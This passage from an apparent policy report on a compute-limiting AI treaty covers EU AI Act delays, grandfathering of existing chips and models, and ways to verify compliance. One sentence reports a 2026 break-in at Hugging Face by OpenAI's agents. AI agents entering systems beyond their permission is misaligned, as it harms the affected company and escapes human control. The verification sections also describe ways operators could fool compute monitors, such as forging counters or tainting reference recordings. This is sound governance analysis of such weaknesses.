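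| Commission's powers to enforce the model duties | August 2026 | unchanged |
| Duties for models already on the market in August 2025 | August 2027 | unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

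*High-risk* systems are those that companies and public bodies use for sensitive purposes, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The classification does not depend on compute, and the dates of the duties for the largest models did not change.

Developers of those models had to comply with their EU duties from August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes or impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes this as an adaptation period. This approach is better than postponing the duties, because companies have to start work, and those that refuse can't later claim that they had no time. Developers needed the year because the voluntary code of practice that explains the duties came out in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

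The year also had a drawback, which became clear just before it ended. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents on 16 July 2026, and the Commission's powers began on 2 August. Even if the Act covered the unreleased model, the Commission could not have compelled OpenAI to hand anything over during the first two weeks. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. A treaty that phases in its penalties should give inspectors the power to ask questions from the first day, because answering is a small burden for companies and the early answers show which parts of the rule don't work.

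### How the EU came to postpone the high-risk duties

Pressure to delay the EU AI Act built up in the summer of 2025. Poland put a possible pause on the agenda for a ministers' meeting in June, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. PYMNTS reported that Germany was "very open" to more time. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the Act confusing and became the first EU head of government to support a pause, according to VinciWorks' *Growing pressure to delay EU AI Act as member states speak out*. Then the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop". They wanted it to cover the Act's duties for AI models as well, according to *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025).

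The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said of the AI Act on 4 July that "there is no grace period, there is no pause". By late September the member states were discussing a pause, but Agence Europe reported in *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* that they were split. The Express Tribune also mentions pressure from the Trump administration. On 19 November the Commission proposed a pause for the high-risk duties.

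The official reasons, given in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), were that technical standards had arrived late and national authorities had been set up slowly, which had made compliance more expensive than expected. The complaint about standards was well founded. The European Commission had asked two European standards bodies in May 2023 to produce them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline, then missed an extended one in August 2025. The first finished standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the matching duty, so without standards each company would have had to work out compliance for itself and hope that the regulator agreed.

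Consumer and civil rights groups objected that the delay would leave people exposed to harmful systems for longer. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the Commission expected the new timetable to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical. That argument is hard to accept for a 16-month delay to the Act's main protections for job applicants and borrowers.

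Other critics doubted that time alone would help. Dariusz Standerski, the Polish minister who had raised the idea, told Politico that a 12-month postponement would be "in vain" if the EU did nothing in the meantime. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU gave itself more time without fixing this. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who later co-led its work on the Omnibus, found a delay acceptable but warned that the law would lose momentum if the delay was long.

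Parliament approved an amended version of the European Commission's proposal in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies that had gambled on a delay came out ahead of those that had already spent money preparing for August.

### Fixed dates, triggers and extensions

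The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk duties apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were ready, or 12 months after for systems in regulated products. Even if the tools were never ready, the duties would have applied from backstop dates of December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The Council and Parliament dropped the link to readiness and turned the backstops into fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

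The computer industry association CCIA Europe wanted fixed dates, while SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the duties to wait for the standards. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but if the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that the tools were ready, the trigger would have started the stand-alone duties in July, five months before the date that now applies.

In a compute treaty, a trigger without a backstop date would be a serious mistake. If a cap applied only "once verification is ready", a government that disliked the cap could block it indefinitely by finding fault with each proposed inspection method. With a backstop date, stalling could delay the cap only for a limited time.

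The length of the transition period should depend on the slowest essential task. In the EU, that task was writing standards. The first standard took 41 months from the Commission's request, but the original timetable left only 24 months between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of duties for stand-alone high-risk systems. Governments can shorten the wait by starting the slow work before they adopt the rule. This matters because AI compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, it would grow 16- to 25-fold during a two-year delay.

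Drafters also have to decide who may extend the period. The AI Act gave no official that power, so the EU had to pass a law, which took eight months. The procedure favoured those who wanted to keep the old date, since it would have stood if the talks had failed. It still didn't protect the date, because most governments and most of Parliament had come to want a later one. A treaty could allow for this by making one short extension possible and a second one difficult:

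> The cap applies from 1 January 2029, or 90 days after the technical body certifies that inspections can begin, whichever is earlier. The parties may postpone that date once, by up to six months, if two thirds of them vote to do so at least three months in advance. The interim limits remain in force until the cap applies.

If the interim limits ended on schedule but the cap was delayed, every operator would have a reason to lobby for delaying the cap.

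Bargaining can also shorten a transition. Before the Commission published its proposal, the press reported that it was considering a one-year pause for generative AI systems already on the market. The Commission proposed six months for marking their output, Parliament's committees wanted three, and the final law gave four.

### The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay

A treaty can give some states longer to comply than others. Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol let developing countries delay the controls on CFCs and halons by ten years. To qualify, a country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person a year and stay below that level during the delay.

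The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person was so loose that China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have consumed some 330,000 tonnes a year, nearly a third of what the whole world used in 1986. A second limit was stricter. When the delay ended, each country's cuts started from the lower of 0.3 kilograms per person and its average consumption in 1995 to 1997. This kept countries that used little from growing into the full allowance at the last moment, but it rewarded high consumption in those three years, a flaw that the 1986 baseline for industrial countries did not have.

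Developing countries froze their CFC consumption in 1999, halved it by 2005 and had to end it by 2010. Industrial countries had brought their own deadline forward to 1996, which widened the gap to 14 years. For several years, factories in some countries could legally make chemicals that were banned in others, and smugglers sold newly made CFCs in the United States as old or recycled stock.

The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay was tolerable for the ozone layer because the countries that received it had caused little of the damage, and their later cuts still counted. Neither condition would hold for a large AI power. GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A ten-year delay granted that year would have covered everything the industry has built since. It makes more sense to give states with few chips longer periods for duties such as setting up an inspectorate.

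Even then, companies from states where the cap already applies could rent data centres in a state with a longer transition period, just as they could in a non-member. That state would therefore need a ceiling on its total H100-equivalents, and the other members would have to apply their rules to their companies' activities abroad.

### The staged plan of Scher and colleagues

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead puts most of the preparation before it takes effect. An appendix sketches six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China begin with joint declarations and research on verification, then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and notify each other before large training runs. In the third stage they negotiate the cap and test inspection methods, and in the fourth the treaty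 takes effect. The last two stages are for making superintelligence safe and eventually building it.

The stages have no dates, and the plan sets no test for moving from one to the next. It also doesn't limit training before the fourth stage. A company that saw the two governments testing inspections in the third stage would know that limits were coming and could train the largest model it could afford before then. A standstill would fit well with the notification duty in the second stage, since both governments would already know about each other's large runs.

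Once the treaty is in force, the plan sets a deadline for each range of cluster sizes. Inspectors reach the largest clusters first, because these can break the ban fastest and are the hardest to hide. The last column below shows how much compute one cluster at the top of each size range could use before its deadline, running at 40% of maximum speed. The ban's threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Monitoring in place by | Compute available before then (FLOP) |
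|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Day 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Smaller clusters get longer deadlines, so a single cluster could do about the same damage whatever its size range. This is a sensible way to set phases, and drafters could use it with other numbers. But it leaves each cluster time for two or three unmonitored forbidden runs. Scher and colleagues assume that chips deliver about 2.5 times as much useful computation, which would allow even more runs. They want governments to track clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty starts. If that works, mainly the smaller clusters remain a problem.

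The draft also sets a transition period for leaving. A state must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must, under supervision, give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Without these duties, the state could use the year to prepare a large training run. A government that had decided to leave might still refuse to hand over its chips.

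### Signs that a transition is failing

Interim steps can show that a state is falling behind while there is still time to do more than extend the final deadline, provided each step has a date and somebody responsible for it. For a one-year transition, a treaty might require a national law by month four, trained inspectors by month eight and a trial inspection by month ten. A state that misses the first date may just have a slow parliament, but if it misses all three and has refused offers of help, it probably doesn't intend to comply.

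The EU had such warnings when the standards bodies missed their first deadline, 16 months before the high-risk duties were due to apply, and when most member states were late in setting up their authorities. An extension then, with a new work plan, would have been less damaging than one that took effect in the final week.

Repeated extensions are worse than long ones because they lead companies to expect more extensions. Suppose a company saves €1 million by waiting if the deadline is extended, but loses €3 million in rushed work and fines if it isn't. Waiting pays off once the company thinks an extension is more than 75% likely. Each extension raises that estimate, so fewer companies prepare for the next deadline, which becomes the argument for extending it again. Buying patterns can also reveal a lack of preparation. If chip orders jump as a cap approaches and no operator has asked for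 an inspection, the industry is using the time to stockpile.

The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the high-risk duties fit with existing product safety law. The stand-alone duties take effect four months later, but only one of the standards was finished as of October 2026.

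## Exempting existing chips, models and data centres

*Grandfathering* exempts things that existed before a rule, temporarily or permanently, while anything new has to comply from the start. It differs from a transition period, which gives everybody the same extra time. The word comes from the American South, where around 1900 several states excused men from voter literacy tests if their grandfathers had been allowed to vote, which in practice meant white men.

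Millions of AI chips and many powerful models would already exist when any compute treaty began, and some data centres would be finished or under contract. Exempting each of these would weaken the treaty in a different way.

Owners usually replace chips because newer ones do more work per unit of electricity, long before the old ones stop working. But an old chip doesn't become less dangerous. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, then in three years 20,000 exempt H100s could train models that would take about 450,000 H100s today.

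A trained model is a file of parameters, or *weights*, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Once a developer has published the weights, ending the exemption has little effect on people who secretly keep their copies. If customers can reach a model only through the developer's own servers, the developer can still change it or switch it off.

An exemption for "the data centre" also covers whatever the owner installs later, and the building can last for decades. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision and draws up to 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. An exempt data centre with enough electricity for 20,000 H100s could therefore run 14,000 B200s instead, which would provide as much computing power as about 32,000 H100s.

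Contracts make it hard to say what counts as existing. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the United States proposed scrapping Japan's new battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished. Japan insisted that the ship was complete, and kept it. In return, the United States finished two battleships it had meant to scrap and Britain was allowed to build two new ones, though all three countries gave up older ships in exchange. A compute treaty would do better to define "existing" by something inspectors can check, such as whether chips were delivered before a date in the past. The Montreal Protocol's clause for planned factories had fixed dates of this kind.

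### The arguments for and against

The usual case for grandfathering is that people relied on the old law. In the reasoning Frisch (2007) sets out, people act to get a good result, and a retroactive law defeats their reasonable expectations by changing that result after they have acted. A company that legally bought 20,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 would have spent about $625 million. A training cap isn't strictly retroactive, since it punishes nobody for past training. It only reduces what the chips can earn from now on, though that may matter just as much to a bank that lent money to buy them.

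Another argument for exempting existing owners is that it removes much of the political opposition to a rule. These owners know what the rule will cost them and have lobbyists, while most of the companies that would build data centres in ten years' time don't exist yet.

Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, argued against such relief in 1986. He saw a possible change in the law as a business risk like any other, and thought protecting investors from it makes them careless. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and will earn $130 million if governments adopt no cap, but only $50 million if they do. At even odds it earns $90 million on average, so a sensible company won't build it. If the company expects an exemption, it expects to earn $130 million either way, so it builds. That investment is bad for society if uncapped training at the site would do at least $80 million of harm.

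Kaplow thought that investors could spread the risk of legal change through insurance or by holding shares in many companies. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, replies that such insurance is largely unavailable because many policyholders would suffer losses at the same time. Unlike a fire that destroys one data centre, a training cap would affect all of them at once. Shavell concludes that new standards should be milder than they otherwise would be. This supports a looser cap for everybody, but gives little reason to exempt only early buyers.

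An earlier article by the same economist, *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell 2008), does defend grandfathering in some cases. It points out that adjusting to a new rule is costly, and that the only benefit is the improvement over what past compliance already achieves. Suppose an unmonitored data centre would cause $10 million of expected harm. An old meter costs $2 million and prevents 80% of that harm, while a new one costs $3 million and prevents 95%. If a data centre already has the old meter, replacing it would cost $3 million and prevent only another $1.5 million of harm.

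| Site | Extra cost of the new meter | Extra harm prevented | Worth requiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New site, choosing between the two meters | $1 million | $1.5 million | yes |
| Existing site with the old meter | $3 million | $1.5 million | no |
| Existing site with no meter | $3 million | $9.5 million | yes |

Shavell's argument supports exempting the owner in the second row, who has already complied with an earlier rule. Most of today's data centres belong in the third row, because no compute rule has ever required them to install anything. The argument would therefore justify exemptions when a treaty body upgrades its equipment standards, but would hardly justify them when the treaty begins.

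### Old power stations under the Clean Air Act

The United States tried grandfathering on a large scale with air pollution. From the 1970s, the Clean Air Act required new power stations and factories to install expensive pollution controls. Under *new source review*, the permit procedure Congress added in 1977, an existing plant had to meet modern standards only if its owner made a major modification. Many lawmakers expected the old plants to close before long, but the exemption gave owners a reason to keep them open.

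In a 1993 study of 44 electric utilities, Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue found that the stricter treatment of new plants had slowed the replacement of old ones. They did not find that the ageing had significantly increased emissions. In 2012 James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found that when the government began to enforce the modification rule more strictly, owners of vulnerable plants invested less in them, again with no discernible effect on emissions. The evidence that grandfathering keeps old equipment running is therefore stronger than the evidence that this increased emissions.

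The comparison between coal plants and chips is imperfect. An old coal plant emits more per unit of electricity than a new one, but the same calculation is no more dangerous on an old chip than on a new one. The problem with an exempt data centre is that it is unsupervised, and it stays that way for as long as its owner postpones a refit.

Favouring incumbents could be a bigger problem for compute than it was for coal. An old power station sells the same electricity as its new competitors, but a data centre exempt from a training cap would be one of the few places where anyone could lawfully train a model above the cap. Its owner could charge very high rents, or sell the site to whoever most wanted to avoid the cap. If drafters grant such an exemption at all, it should end when the site changes hands and exclude training for outside customers.

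American regulators also spent years arguing about what counted as a modification. Routine maintenance didn't, so owners described large projects as maintenance, and in 1999 the government sued several utilities over this. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to settle the matter by classing the replacement of parts with equivalent ones as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the unit's value. An owner could have rebuilt an entire plant in five steps under that rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2006. A compute treaty can use a percentage too, but it should add up every change since the cut-off date.

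### Article 111 of the AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Article 111* already sets the EU's terms for older AI. The Omnibus rewrote part of it in 2026.

| What was already there | Cut-off date | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models on the market | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
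| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | As for other high-risk systems | Must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| AI components of large EU databases, such as those for visas and borders | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |

None of these exemptions protects a practice that the Act bans. Older general-purpose models are exempt for two years, which amounts to a long transition period, but a private company's high-risk system can stay exempt permanently.

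In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council explain that that second exemption also covers later sales. Once a single unit has been lawfully sold before the cut-off date, the provider may keep selling units of the same type and model without any additional obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. A company that sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 could still be selling it under the exemption in 2035.

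This makes the postponement of the high-risk duties more serious, because the cut-off date moved with them. Under the original timetable, software first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. The Omnibus gave companies 16 more months to prepare, but anything they bring to market in those months and then leave unchanged never has to comply. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this combination of delay and exemption "a loophole", according to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained* (2026).

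Software rarely stays the same, so a lot depends on the word "significant". The preamble to the original Act equates a significant change with a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not foresee in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. But a grandfathered system never had a conformity assessment, so there is no list of foreseen changes to compare an update with. A change of purpose is easier to recognise. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of somebody repurposing a system designed for an ordinary use for a high-risk one, and warns that such changes can bring new duties for outsiders as well as for the original provider.

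### When an updated model is still the old model

Whether a changed general-purpose model still counts as the same model depends on who changes it. Under the European Commission guidelines, a provider's own updates are part of the model produced by the "foundational training run", the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities. The extra time for older models covers their whole life cycle, including these updates.

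Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) concludes that a provider could argue for keeping the August 2027 deadline after updating an old model, unless it carries out a new large pre-training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and an upgrade, Opus 4.1, on 5 August, three days after the cut-off. Under the guidelines, the two would count as one older model unless the upgrade involved a new pre-training run. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, and its status depends on where its pre-training began and whether an earlier version was already on the market, not on its new name.

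The Commission had considered a stricter test, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. Under the draft, a provider's changes to its own model would have created a new model once they used more than a third of the original training compute. In the final version, the one-third rule applies only to other companies that modify a model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

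Suppose a developer released a model in July 2025 that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In 2026 it adds another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. This doubles the model's training compute and may make it far more capable, but the model keeps its old status. An outside company that added half as much compute would become the provider of the modified model and immediately have duties. That seems backwards, because the original developer knows the model best and has the staff to comply. The gap also matters more now that developers use much more compute on training after the pre-training run.

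An April 2026 copy of the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* still presents the July 2025 text as the Commission's interpretation, which the Commission can amend or withdraw when experience or the market changes. Providers may first get an answer about a particular update in private. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has mostly relied on technical talks with companies and expects to hold more. But the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

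Even in August 2027, the requirements will be weaker for old models than for new ones. Providers won't have to retrain a model, or make it "unlearn" data, where this is impossible for past actions, where they no longer have the information, or where retrieving it would be disproportionately hard. They must disclose and justify such gaps. This is sensible enough for copyright paperwork, but a compute treaty couldn't accept missing records of how much training a model had.

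A treaty could avoid most of these disputes by counting all training compute used on a model after the cut-off date, no matter who does the training. The developer would register the exact weights file as of that date, and the model would lose its exemption once the total compute used for later training passed a fixed number of FLOP.

### Declaring and moving existing chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also limits its exemption for existing models. It lets people keep using models that predate the agreement, because many of the weights are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty counts any further training of an old model as post-training, which it bans above 10²³ FLOP per run. A site with 20,000 H100s reaches that limit in about three and a half hours.

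The draft treaty doesn't extend this leniency to hardware. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. The draft's appendix gives the smallest of these clusters two years, so the two timetables need reconciling. Data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually stay where they are, with tamper-evident equipment and better physical security. Clusters below 1,000 have to move to a secure site. The appendix doesn't give a general rule for those in between.

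Owners keep their chips and can go on running permitted models on them through remote access, much as cloud customers do now. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips from owners who don't want to keep them, including broken ones at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them. Owners who keep their chips in a monitored site could get subsidised electricity. If the US government seized chips, it would have to pay for them under the Constitution's Takings Clause.

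Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will still matter when newer, faster ones outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If 100,000 H100s are enough to train a forbidden model, they will still be enough when the world has a hundred million newer chips. The argument is convincing, and steadily improving algorithms make it stronger.

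They also reject destroying the existing stock. That would give the world more warning, since a state that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. But it would end the use of AI models that they consider safe, and they doubt that governments would agree to it.

The plan has practical weaknesses. The secure sites may not have room for the chips, and the draft says governments might have to build more sites. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a state breaks the treaty, but a defence ministry would object to moving its own chips for the same reason. The whole plan also depends on finding the chips that owners don't declare.

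### Five ways to treat one data centre

Take an invented treaty with two rules. It caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP per model, and it requires tamper-proof meters in every data centre with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. One company opened a data centre with 20,000 H100s a year before the treaty began. At 40% of maximum speed the site delivers

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second,

so it reaches the cap in about two weeks and can perform 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three years.

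| Design | Terms | Largest model the site could train in three years (FLOP) | Uncontrolled after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Neither rule ever applies to the site | 7.6 × 10²⁶, or more with new chips | The site, its future chips and all its models |
| Expiry date | Both rules apply after 18 months | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Models trained before the expiry date, and their copies |
| Loss on modification | Both rules apply once the owner has replaced or added 10% of the chips | 7.6 × 10²⁶ if the owner changes little | All training on the original chips, and the resulting models |
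| Registration | No meters, but the owner registers every chip, obeys the cap and admits inspectors every three months | 10²⁵ lawfully; 6.3 × 10²⁵ by cheating between visits | Whatever the chips do between visits |
| Buyout | The government buys the chips and moves them to a monitored site | None with these chips | The money, the empty building and its power supply |

Ending the exemption when the hardware is modified works almost as badly here as full exemption. The owner can keep the exemption by leaving the hardware alone, and better training software doesn't count as a modification. The expiry date does bring the site under control in the end, but it also gives the owner a reason to spend the first 18 months training a single enormous model, which will still exist afterwards.

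Registration works much better because it separates the hardware from its use. There is a case for sparing owners an expensive refit of chips that predate the treaty, but future training runs need no exemption. Inspections every three months are still too infrequent for a site that can reach the cap in two weeks. Inspectors could visit every ten days until the owner installs meters, and the exemption from meters could expire after a year.

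Buying the chips would cost up to $625 million, less a year's depreciation. The owner could spend the money on new chips, so a buyout makes sense only if the treaty also controls new sales. A buyout could also encourage people to buy chips to sell to the government, unless the offer covers only chips they owned before negotiations began. For clusters of a few dozen chips, paying the owners is probably cheaper than sending inspectors for years.

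Owners may also hold out for a better price. Germany dealt with this when it closed coal-fired power stations. In auctions that began in 2020, operators bid for compensation, and the lowest bids generally won. The maximum price started at €165,000 per megawatt and fell in later years, and plants that hadn't won by the end faced closure without payment. A government buying chips could similarly lower its price every quarter, which would suit chips because they lose value anyway.

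None of the five designs covers training done in the year before the treaty. In that year the site could have trained a model with 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times the cap. If the company has kept the weights on its own servers, the treaty can still require it to register the model, protect it from theft and count further training. If the company has published the weights, the treaty can regulate little except the large clusters on which other people might train the model further.

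## Detecting violations when a government does not cooperate

A cap, a transition period or an exemption is useful only if other states find out when a government ignores it. *Verification* means checking declarations and searching for undeclared activity. Some of this work happens inside the suspected state and needs its government's permission, while the rest can be done from outside.

| Step | Host government's consent | What is left if it refuses |
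|---|---|---|
| Collect declarations of chips and sites | Needed | Estimates by other states |
| Compare them with chip sales | Not needed for imported chips, needed for chips made at home | Records of foreign memory and machinery sales |
| Check declared sites | Needed | Satellite images of the buildings |
| Search for undeclared sites | Not needed for satellites and spying, needed for overflights and electricity records | Satellites and spying |
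| Resolve an ambiguous finding | Needed for entry, but a treaty can obtain it in advance | The refusal itself, which a treaty can class as a violation |
| Decide who is responsible | Not needed | A judgement from outside evidence |

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the same work into three sub-problems. "Preventing escape from the control regime" means preventing misuse of monitored chips. "Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition" means sending every new chip to a monitored facility. "Detecting hidden capacity" means finding chips that are already outside those facilities. Most of the eight proposals they compared focus on monitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models need less compute. If chip tracking worked perfectly, that search would be necessary only once, when the treaty began.

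### Comparing declarations with chip sales

A useful declaration lists every covered chip by serial number, owner and site, so inspectors can compare it with sellers' records. Suppose those records show that a country has received 120,000 H100s. Its government declares 95,000 and documents the destruction of 3,000 and the export of another 10,000. That leaves 12,000 missing, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 24 days. Nuclear inspectors call the equivalent remainder "material unaccounted for" and always expect some, because uranium sticks to pipes. Chips are easier to count, but a gap still isn't proof of cheating, because dealers resell chips and companies lose paperwork.

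Public records already identify the owners of most frontier AI chips. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million of these chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit still allows for a powerful cluster, since a million H100s would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, though they would need about as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces.

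Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. The data centres that Epoch AI had identified held 15% of the total, though the project looked only for large ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) nevertheless recommends tracking chips rather than looking for buildings, because few companies make chips and because distributed training lets many small sites train a model together.

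Chips could be designed to prove their location by answering signals from servers in known places. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres from the server. The check depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else.

Comparing sales works best against a country that imports its chips, since its government can't stop a foreign manufacturer from sharing its sales records. It works poorly against a country that makes its own chips. Counting Huawei's chips, for example, would require inspectors inside Chinese factories, with Beijing's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for frontier chips infeasible at present because the plants are too large and complex. A known factory underreporting its output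 would be more likely.

### Checking a declared site without seeing its secrets

Counting the chips in a declared data centre is relatively easy. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately, using site visits, serial numbers and security cameras. But the count doesn't show what the chips have been computing, and companies and armies won't hand over their code and weights to prove what they ran.

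The usual answer is *compute accounting* combined with re-running a sample of the work. In outline:

1. The operator logs every job and records a *hash* of its code, data and intermediate weights. A hash is a short number computed from a file. It changes if anybody alters the file, but nobody can rebuild the file from it.
2. Inspectors choose some stretches of the log at random.
3. The operator loads the files for those stretches into a small cluster that both sides have searched and guard together, so that neither can carry data out.
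4. The cluster repeats the work and reports only whether the results match the log.
5. Inspectors add up the chip-hours of all the confirmed jobs and subtract them from what the site could have delivered. The remainder has to be too small for a forbidden run.

If 1% of the logged stretches of computation are false and inspectors test 300, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. These tests can't detect jobs that the operator never logged, so inspectors also need an independent estimate of how hard the chips worked, for example from power meters.

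In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar pairing of special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres with a jointly verified data centre that does the confidential checking. They also judged which kinds of agreement states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. States could already verify a joint AI project, as well as transfers of chips or knowledge if the sender accepts the risk of misuse. They could verify rules on what data centres compute only after the five years, and rules on AI in weapons would be difficult to verify even then. These judgements allow for developers training large models across many small sites and for fast improvement in algorithms, both of which would make verification harder.

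*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Each could in principle establish compliance on its own, but states would use several in case one failed.

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness | Ready today? | Host's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Logs the chip's activity for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers; old chips may need replacing | Partly; secure versions don't exist | Needed |
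| Network taps | Copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with declared work | Hard to build and secure | No | Needed |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Estimate total work, which re-run samples then have to explain | Needs trusted clusters and new analysis methods | No, early experiments | Needed |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reward and protect staff who report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal | Yes | Needed to protect staff at home |
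| Interviews of staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | People can lie | Yes | Needed inside the country |
| National intelligence | Uses spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Hard for third parties to check | Yes | Not needed |

All the detection methods ready today rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to be possible to circumvent until research progresses substantially. They also warn that inspection can leak secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs it.

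Sensors for detecting undeclared training have improved recently. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a coil around a chip's power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idling, training models and running models (inference). A detector that had learned only the permitted patterns, idling and inference, flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

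One false alarm is a good result for a single chip, but it is too few to establish a rate. If the observed rate held, a site with a detector on each of 10,000 chips would produce some 27,000 false alarms a day. The detector also depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making that recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and later fail to flag it.

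According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), somebody with full control of a server can falsify a chip's own records by resetting, forging or suppressing its counters. Moving the measurements into a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a processor, isn't a safe solution, because researchers have repeatedly broken into the enclaves that Intel and AMD sell. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) addresses the narrower task of proving that a known cluster ran nothing undeclared. It does not address whether the declared work was allowed.

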